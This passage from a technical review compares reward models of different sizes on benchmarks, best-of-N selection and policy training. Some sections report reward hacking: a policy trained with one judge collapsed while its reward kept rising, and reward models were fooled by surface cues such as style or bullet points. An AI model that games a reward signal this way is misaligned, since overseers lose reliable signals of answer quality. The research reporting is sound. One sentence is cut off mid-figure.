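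The two J1 generative judges score 73.4 on RM-Bench at 8 billion parameters and 82.7 at 70 billion, a gain of 3.0 points per doubling of parameter count. Malik and colleagues' scalar models gained only 1.1 to 1.3 points per doubling over the same range, though on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2.

Yue, Wu and colleagues tested two more generative series on both versions of RewardBench in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). They left out RewardBench 2's Ties domain and set aside some items for developing their own method, so their scores do not match those on the public leaderboards.

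| Models | Sizes in billions | RewardBench 2, five domains | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 7 and 32 | 44.3 and 60.2 | 80.0 and 87.7 |
| Rubric-RM | 4 and 8 | 51.3 and 54.4 | 71.7 and 76.9 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 4 and 8 | 55.8 and 57.0 | 80.4 and 82.4 |

RRM, a series of reward models trained to reason before judging, gains 7.3 points per doubling of parameter count on RewardBench 2, the most of any series here that starts at 7 billion parameters or more. Its scores rise by 12 to 20 points in every domain, including Focus, Safety and precise instructions, where scalar models scored lower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

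Rubric-RM also improves with size, but both of its models score below the untrained Qwen3 models of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM scores below even the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on both benchmarks. Rubric-RM writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then judges the answers against it. Yue and colleagues found that such lists often omit the criterion that separates the answers, because the model writes them from the prompt alone. Writing more text before the verdict therefore does not help by itself.

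Better instructions can raise a reward model's score more than extra parameters do. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger language model, write a reusable guide to judging each domain, based on 100 example cases. With these guides in its prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 55.8 to 67.6 on RewardBench 2, passing the 32-billion RRM model. The 8-billion model rose from 57.0 to 70.5, so its lead over the 4-billion one grew from 1.2 points to 2.9. The test cases were separate from the 100 examples but came from the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gains.

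As with scalar models, these comparisons are most reliable within one paper. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 Instruct model scores 85.2 on RewardBench in its developers' tests but 76.8 in tests by Yue and colleagues, and this 8.4-point gap is larger than most of the size effects.

### Solving the problem before judging it

Size may help generative reward models more than scalar ones because only the generative models can solve the problem themselves and compare the answers with their own solutions, which lets them use any problem-solving ability that comes with size.

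Under the RM-R1 prompt, the model first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics, code or a question that needs specialist knowledge, it writes its own solution and then checks both answers against it. For a chat task, it writes criteria suited to the question, weights them and uses them to judge the answers.

A simple calculation shows how solving ability would turn into judging accuracy. Suppose that a model solves a share p of the problems, always picks the right answer when it has solved the problem, and otherwise guesses between the two. Its accuracy is

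$$A = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

The three Instruct models score 67.0, 75.4 and 80.2 on RM-Bench mathematics, which corresponds to solving 34%, 51% and 60% of the problems. These percentages are only illustrative, because a judge can sometimes spot a mistake in a problem it cannot solve. With four answers instead of two, as in RewardBench 2, the formula becomes p + (1 − p)/4, where p is the share of problems solved. Each extra percentage point of problems solved then adds 0.75 points of accuracy instead of 0.5.

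Training a model to reason can also raise p. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scores 83.9 on the same mathematics problems, compared with 80.2 for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

Other experiments confirm that reasoning helps but do not show that it helps because the model solves the problem. RM-R1 reports that its 32-billion model averaged 77.4 across three benchmarks when trained to output only the verdict, compared with 81.2 for the reasoning version. The difference was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RMB consists of everyday requests, so much of the benefit came from tasks with no problem to solve. A 14-billion model's scores also rose as its output limit increased from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

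Telling the model to solve the problem first also helped less than reinforcement learning. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 86.3 to 94.4. Asking the model to write criteria left the score almost unchanged at 94.2. Also having it separate reasoning tasks from chat tasks, and solve the reasoning tasks itself, raised the score to 96.3.

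Each of these experiments used a single model size, so none of them can show that reasoning makes size more useful. That requires testing two sizes, each with and without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues came closest with a pair of Qwen3 models, where size helped more when the models reasoned first. The result fits the proposed mechanism, but it comes from one team and covers only one doubling in model size.

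### Hard mathematics

If size helps because larger models can solve more problems, it should also help scalar models when the problems are hard enough. In *AceMath* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained scalar reward models for mathematics on 356,000 problems with six answers each. Language models of many sizes wrote the answers, and a program labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing its final result with a reference from GPT-4o-mini.

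In the best-of-8 test, each reward model scored eight answers per problem, drawn at random from a pool of 64 written by eight language models. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the highest-scored answer was correct. It also gives the percentages for two reference points: choosing the most common answer among the eight, and a perfect judge that picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

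| Dataset | Most common answer | 7-billion reward model | 72-billion reward model | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 96.2 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| MATH, school competition problems | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| Gaokao, Chinese college entrance exam | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 82.1 |
| College Math | 45.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 | 56.4 |
| Olympiad problems | 42.7 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 59.0 |
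| Minerva Math, undergraduate science | 41.2 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 56.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 78.2 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
| Average | 65.0 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 77.2 |

The average gain from size is only 2.1 points, or 0.6 per doubling. But a reward model can add at most 12.2 points on this test, since taking the most common answer already scores 65.0 and a perfect judge would score 77.2. The small reward model gains 20% of that difference and the large one 37%. On the MMLU questions, the shares are 14% and 49%.

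Most of the gain comes from MMLU, Minerva Math and the Olympiad problems, which need advanced knowledge or long reasoning. College Math gained only 0.4 points despite having some of the lowest scores in the table, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

General-purpose reward models, which had not learned to judge this kind of mathematics, did worse than taking the most common answer, and their size made almost no difference. InternLM2's 7- and 20-billion-parameter models average 62.5 and 61.3, and Skywork's 8- and 27-billion-parameter models average 62.3 and 62.8.

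Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained reward models of several sizes from Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tracked their best-of-8 results as the models trained on more data. On GSM8K, models of every size improved steadily, and the larger ones did better. On Minerva Math, the MMLU questions and the Olympiad problems, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved with more data, while those with 14 and 32 billion kept improving.

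This is the clearest published case in which more data could not make up for a lack of size. However, every model went through the data only once, so the smallest ones might have needed longer training. The experiment also added data without improving its quality, so it does not show how careful curation would have affected a small model.

Which problems are too hard for a small model also changes as starting models improve. On RM-Bench mathematics, the R3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters score 93.0, 93.2 and 93.8. Size makes almost no difference there because even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model can judge nearly all the problems once it has learned to reason about them. On code, the same models score lower, at 74.7, 75.9 and 79.1, and the gap between them is wider. Size seems to help most on problems near the limit of what the smaller model can solve.

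### A 400-million-parameter model that matches a much larger one

One result seems to contradict the findings on hard problems. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) describes TinyRM, a family of reward models with 150 and 400 million parameters. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, a 400-million-parameter version scores 91.2, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, 175 times its size, scores 90.6.

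TinyRM starts from ModernBERT, an encoder. An encoder reads the whole text at once and learns to fill in missing words, whereas most language models read from left to right and learn to predict the next word. Pan therefore turned the comparison of two answers into a fill-in-the-blank task. The model reads a short instruction such as "Which response is more correct?", then both answers, then a sentence stating that the better option is choice 0 or choice 1, with the number left blank. Training raises the probability of the right number. This worked much better than the usual method of adding a layer that outputs a score.

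Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. The reasoning specialist was trained on about 55,000 of Skywork's 2024 pairs, and the safety and chat specialists on Skywork pairs combined with other public data. Pan froze some of the lower layers in each specialist to preserve what ModernBERT had already learned about language. For reasoning, she also used DoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of changing all the model's weights.

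| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| NVIDIA's SteerLM reward model | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialists come close to the large model on reasoning and safety but trail it by 11 points on chat. Pan suggests that larger models benefit from the conversational training their developers gave them, and that good public data on chat preferences is scarce. Starting the chat specialist's training with ordinary conversations raised its score to 83.9.

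The comparison favours TinyRM in two ways. Each specialist handles only one kind of task, and a single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three does 10.8 points worse overall. TinyRM is also given both answers at once, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately. Pan acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like, but argues that developers could use the models this way in practice.

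Size still matters within the TinyRM family, where the 400-million-parameter specialists beat the 150-million-parameter ones by 8.0 points overall, or 5.7 points per doubling of parameter count.

The match with the 70-billion-parameter model reflects the design of RewardBench more than skill at judging reasoning. *RM-R1* reports scores of only 53.0 on RM-Bench mathematics and 49.3 on RM-Bench code, about the same as guessing, for what appears to be the same NVIDIA model. Its Reasoning and Safety scores are identical in both sources. A model can therefore score over 90 on RewardBench's Reasoning section with almost no ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the same language model wrote both.

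The mathematics pairs in that section have an obvious weakness, which Liu, Chen and colleagues discuss in *AceMath*. A person wrote each correct solution and GPT-4 wrote each incorrect one, so a reward model can often pick the right answer by recognising the human style, which is usually shorter and less detailed. Another benchmark, RewardMATH, uses the same kind of problem but has language models write all the solutions, one correct and nine incorrect. If a reward model's errors on RewardBench were independent and really reflected its ability to judge mathematics, its expected score on RewardMATH would be its RewardBench accuracy to the ninth power:

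| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Expected on RewardMATH | Actual on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 98.7 | 88.9 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | 96.9 | 75.1 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 95.1 | 63.6 | 34.0 |
| AceMath, 7 billion | 92.6 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| AceMath, 72 billion | 97.1 | 76.7 | 68.9 |

The general-purpose models score far below the expected scores, while the two AceMath models score within 8 points of theirs. ArmoRM has the highest score in the table on RewardBench and the lowest on RewardMATH. The gap between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter AceMath models is 4.5 points on RewardBench and 11.2 on RewardMATH, so the advantage of size is much clearer when style is a less reliable clue to the right answer.

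Nobody has published a RewardMATH or RM-Bench score for TinyRM, so it is unclear how much of its 91.2 depends on style. But a 400-million-parameter encoder like TinyRM probably cannot solve competition mathematics, since the half-billion-parameter model in the AceMath experiment learned little about hard problems. TinyRM's high score is better evidence that RewardBench's reasoning pairs contain cues a small model can learn than that reasoning needs few parameters.

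## Whether high-scoring small models hold up in use

If small reward models rank high on leaderboards by relying on surface cues, as TinyRM probably does in part, their advantage should disappear when they choose answers for users or train a policy. Few researchers have tested this across model sizes, because each reward model has to score thousands of new answers or guide a full training run. In existing tests, small models trained on good data mostly keep their lead, but benchmark scores predict best-of-N results much better than policy training results.

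### Picking one answer out of sixteen

Malik and colleagues ran the largest best-of-N test of whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven existing tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers graded the highest-scoring ones. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got most of their 16 attempts right, so the reward models' choices would have made little difference.

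The average grade correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. Factuality was the domain that best predicted the results, and Math was a good predictor for mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests uses the skills they measure. The gain on Factuality from moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters should therefore carry over to best-of-N, but most of the large models' net lead came from Ties and may not carry over.

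The 113 models' scores varied widely, which tends to raise a correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of their own reward models, all with 8 billion parameters. They trained three of these models on pairs whose labels they had deliberately flipped. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of a policy trained with each reward model.

| Starting model and training pairs | Models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
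|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu; Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu; Tülu pairs with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu; Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct; Tülu pairs, with or without Skywork's | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 result is 0.92 across all 17 models and 0.66 without the three flipped models. Among the remaining 14, each extra point on RewardBench 2 goes with about 0.24 more points in best-of-16. At that rate, the 3.3 points that a Llama reward model gained from scaling to 70 billion parameters would correspond to about 0.8 points in best-of-16. The 12.3 points that Skywork's new data added to an 8-billion-parameter model would correspond to about 3,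 if the trend continues that far.

Some of the gain from data seems limited to the benchmark. Two reward models in the table started from the Tülu model and learned only from Skywork's 2024 pairs. They scored at least 5 points higher on RewardBench 2 than any model trained from the same start on the Tülu pairs alone, but lower in best-of-16 than all but one of those models. The Skywork pairs may suit the RewardBench team's style of question, which would explain this result. The comparison slightly favours the Tülu pairs, though, because they include answers by the same Tülu model that wrote the 16 answers.

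Malik and colleagues do not say whether the larger of the 113 reward models did better or worse in best-of-16 than their benchmark scores predict. The 0.87 therefore applies to reward models in general and does not show that a small model and a large one with the same score are equally useful.

### Best-of-N at different sizes

The LMArena post *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick and colleagues, reports PPE results for reward models of different sizes. It lists how often each model's top-scored answer to PPE's checkable questions was right. The researchers also used nine of the reward models to train policies, which Chatbot Arena users then compared. A higher Arena score means that users preferred the policy more often.

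| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Best-of-N score (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 | 65.0 | 1216 |
| Athene | 8 | 57.9 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7 | 57.3 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8 | 59.7 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8 | 56.7 | 1189 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 8 | 56.6 | 1176 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 27 | 54.7 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 59.8 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 | 57.4 | 1172 |

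Within a family, larger models did better in best-of-N. Nexusflow's Athene reward models gained 7.1 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, or 2.3 per doubling. InternLM2's smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 51.0, and the family gained 3.2 points per doubling from there to 7 billion and 1.7 from 7 to 20 billion. Gains on the benchmarks were similar and also shrank as models grew. Across families, size and score were again only loosely related. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 0.1 points above the 7-billion InternLM2 model. For the 13 trained reward models in the full list, the correlation between log size and score is 0.49.

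A larger N can also make the result worse. It raises the chance that one answer is right, but also the chance that an error in the reward model gives one answer too high a score. On a set of programming problems, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' picks got worse as the number of answers grew. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the same test with their V2 models on five tasks. The picks kept improving as N grew, except for those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions. This exception is consistent with very small models struggling on the hardest problems, but a single curve is weak evidence.

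The V2 models also did well on RMB's lists of answers. The average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Score on lists |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 8 | 58.7 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 27 | 61.5 |
| RM-R1, built from Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 32 | 65.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 | 68.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 | 72.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 4 | 74.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 8 | 76.2 |

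The 0.6-billion-parameter model beat all the older and larger ones, and each larger V2 model beat the one before it. However, RMB is a benchmark that uses GPT-4's ratings as the correct answers, so it does not test use as the best-of-16 experiment does. For the V2 models, the policies trained with them are stronger evidence.

### Policy training with reward models of one size

Each of the 17 reward models in the first table was used to train a policy with PPO, starting from the Tülu model that had generated the 16 answers. That model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3.

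The nine reward models in the first row produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged over 19 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Across the nine models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result is −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, since two of the three with flipped labels either failed to improve the policy or made it much worse.

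All 17 reward models have 8 billion parameters, so the runs do not test size directly, but they suggest that a size advantage might matter little. Increasing the parameter count from 8 to 70 billion raised RewardBench 2 scores by 3 or 4 points, and a score difference five times as large had no visible effect on the policies. If the plateau also holds for larger reward models, any benefit from their extra parameters would not show up in PPO with this policy.

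The highest-scoring reward models did worst among those with correct labels. The three that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct led the group on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between these reward models and the policy, which came from the Tülu line. The two reward models trained only on Skywork prompts also lagged by 2 to 3 points, which the researchers attribute to the difference between those prompts and the ones used in PPO. They repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

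They do not explain why the mismatch hurts. One possible explanation is that a Llama-based reward model pushes a Tülu policy towards Llama's writing style instead of towards better answers. In another of their experiments, reward models ranked answers from their own starting model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the runs used only one policy and one training algorithm.

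### The V2 policy runs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained policies with four reward models that differed in size and training data. They started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and averaged the results of four tests of open-ended conversation and instruction following.

| Reward model | Average on seven benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
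| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork, 2024, 8 billion | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork, 2024, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The reward models rank in the same order with both policies as they do on the seven-benchmark average. The small V2 models still beat the older 27-billion-parameter model in use, although the 4-billion model leads by only 1.2 points with the Qwen policy. With the 8-billion V2 model, both policies also slightly beat the instruction-tuned versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which score 40.2 and 51.2.

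On the 2024 data, the 27-billion-parameter reward model also produced better policies than the 8-billion one, by 2.8 and 3.1 points. Changing the data helped two to three times as much. Replacing the older 8-billion model with the V2 model built from the same starting model added 9.3 points for the Llama policy and 6.4 for the Qwen policy. This is roughly the pattern on the benchmarks, and it is the best available evidence that the small models' success extends beyond the benchmarks.

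However, the developers ran this test themselves, and some of their choices favour the V2 models. They took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data, so the V2 reward models had probably seen similar prompts, while the 2024 models were trained on a much smaller set. Malik and colleagues found that reward models work less well in policy training when the prompts are unfamiliar. Language models grade the answers in all four tests and also labelled much of the V2 data, so the graders and the V2 data may favour similar answers. The paper reports one result for each combination, without repeated runs.

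These results also disagree with those of Malik and colleagues. The Llama policies differ by more than 9 points, so there was no plateau, and using a reward model from a different family than the policy did no obvious harm. The best reward model for the Qwen policy started from Llama, and the Llama policy did better with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model than with the older Llama-based one. The plateau may be missing because the V2 tests measure open-ended chat, where reinforcement learning from preferences has more room to help than in tests of mathematics and facts. The disagreement over mismatched families remains unexplained.

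### Votes on policies trained with nine reward models

Frick and colleagues provide an independent check that relies on human votes. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, they built a dataset that paired its top-scored answer to each prompt, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer at a randomly drawn rank. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each dataset with DPO, so the copies differed only in the reward model used to build their data.

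Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies blind, together with three unmodified Llama models, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The best and worst policies were only 44 Arena points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. The 95% intervals are about 9 points on each side. Four of the nine reward models had no detectable benefit over the untrained Llama model, which scored 1178. Nemotron, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model were among these four, although they are three of the four largest reward models.

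Larger reward models did not produce better policies overall. The correlation between log size and Arena score is −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The 70-billion Athene model produced the best policy and the 340-billion Nemotron model produced the worst. Only Athene and InternLM2 have two models each. Athene's 70-billion model beat its 8-billion one by 7 points, which is less than the uncertainty. InternLM2's 20-billion model lost to its 7-billion one by 31 points, well beyond the uncertainty, even though it had done better in best-of-N. The 7-billion model had agreed slightly more often with Arena users on PPE's preference half, so the reversal may reflect a difference in taste instead of ability.

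RewardBench scores were a poor predictor of policy results. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two using these votes, but they give the coefficients only in a chart. For the seven models other than the Athene pair, published RewardBench scores from 87.6 to 93.8 correlate with the Arena scores at about −0.85. A developer who chose the highest-ranked of these seven would have picked Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose policy was no better than the untrained one, over InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model, whose policy was the best of the seven. By late 2024, a high RewardBench score had become a poor reason to choose a reward model of any size.

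PPE's own measure, how often a reward model agreed with Arena users' votes, was the best predictor of the Arena result, with a reported correlation of 0.77. For nine models, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category on the same nine models, so the best figure is likely to be partly luck. Still, it is useful to know that a reward model's weakest category predicted the Arena result better than its average did, which the researchers attribute to policies exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

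Two other cautions apply. Frick and several of his co-authors also developed the Athene models, which came first and second, although blind voting limits how much this could have affected the ranking. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy has fewer chances to exploit a reward model's errors than under PPO, where it keeps generating new answers.

### Two judges with equal scores

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, the 32-billion-parameter RRM and an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two score within a point of each other on three benchmarks: 88.5 and 87.9 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, 74.7 and 74.1 on HelpSteer3, and 65.1 and 65.2 on the preference half of PPE. They then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

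The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, but performance collapsed with the 32-billion-parameter judge, a sign that the policy had learned to get higher rewards without giving better answers.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasoning. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare the reasoning behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation and counted how often the two disagreed. For instance, a judge might correctly pick the more sympathetic of two replies, but do so because it has bullet points, and a policy trained with that judge can learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning disagreed with the reference in 59.0% of RRM's correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% of the smaller judge's. The gap was similar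 on the other two benchmarks.

RRM's larger size probably did not cause the problem. Its developers had trained it to judge, and Lai and colleagues found that training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasoning worse. The 14-billion-parameter model had no such training. It also belongs to the same family as the policy, and that kind of match helped in the Tülu runs.

The same paper compares size more cleanly by using judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters to train the same policy. Some judges were Qwen3 models with no further training, some were trained only on whether their verdicts were correct, and some were trained with R-Align, which also requires sound reasoning. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training.

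| Judge | Policy with 8-billion judge | Policy with 14-billion judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 | 1.8 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 |

The larger judge produced the better policy in all three rows, though it was less than twice the size of the smaller one. Training with R-Align instead of on verdicts alone added 2.1 and 2.3 points at the two sizes, so the 8-billion judge trained with R-Align beat the 14-billion judge trained on verdicts alone. Each figure seems to come from a single run, but the consistent direction is some evidence that the advantage of size carries over to policy training when the judges are trained the same way. Accuracy scores reflected only part of that advantage. From the smaller untrained judge to the larger one, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by only 1.2 points, while the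 share of verdicts that were both right and well reasoned rose by 5.0.

Lai and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a weak predictor of policy results, with correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three benchmarks, against 0.92 to 0.96 for their own measure of sound reasoning. Much of that weakness appears to come from the RRM run. For the six judges in the table other than RRM, the correlations are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. Accuracy predicts policy results moderately well among closely related judges, but it did not predict the one serious failure. The reasoning measure did, though Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them.

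*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also makes size an unlikely cause of the collapse. The study used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 labels from that model and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its true score, as measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, first rose and then fell. With best-of-N sampling, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the start and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model, so it peaked at α²/(4β). Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher true scores, and α and β changed smoothly with size. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs were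 equally hard to exploit, whether they reached that loss through size or data. All these models are small by current standards, and the reward models were trained on perfectly consistent labels, which real preference data never has.

### Choosing a size from a leaderboard

For best-of-N, a rank on RewardBench 2 is a reasonable guide. A small model that leads a larger one by ten points will probably pick better answers, but a lead of two or three points translates to less than one point in practice. Developers who need a reward model for mathematics or factual questions can look at the scores in those two domains, which predict results better than Focus or Ties. A small model's high rank is a reason to start with it, but on the evidence from Athene and InternLM2, a larger model with the same recipe is still likely to be better.

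Developers can use leaderboard rank to rule out bad reward models for policy training, but not to choose among good ones. In the Tülu runs, the useful threshold was somewhere between 42 and 50 on RewardBench 2, and every reward model above it that matched the policy and its prompts did about equally well. Rank therefore does not justify paying for a 70-billion-parameter reward model in PPO. It does not show that an 8-billion-parameter one is safe either, since the collapse with RRM occurred despite equal scores. Developers would learn more from a short training run with each candidate, checked on tests that do not use the reward model's own scores, than from a ten-place difference in rank.

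Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top-ranked model's training recipe instead of using the model itself, and to apply that recipe to a model from the same family as their own policy. Developers could then choose a size to fit their budget. They cannot yet do this with the highest-ranked small models, because Skywork had not released the 26 million preference pairs used to train them when Zhilin Wang examined the series. No one outside the company has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on those pairs.
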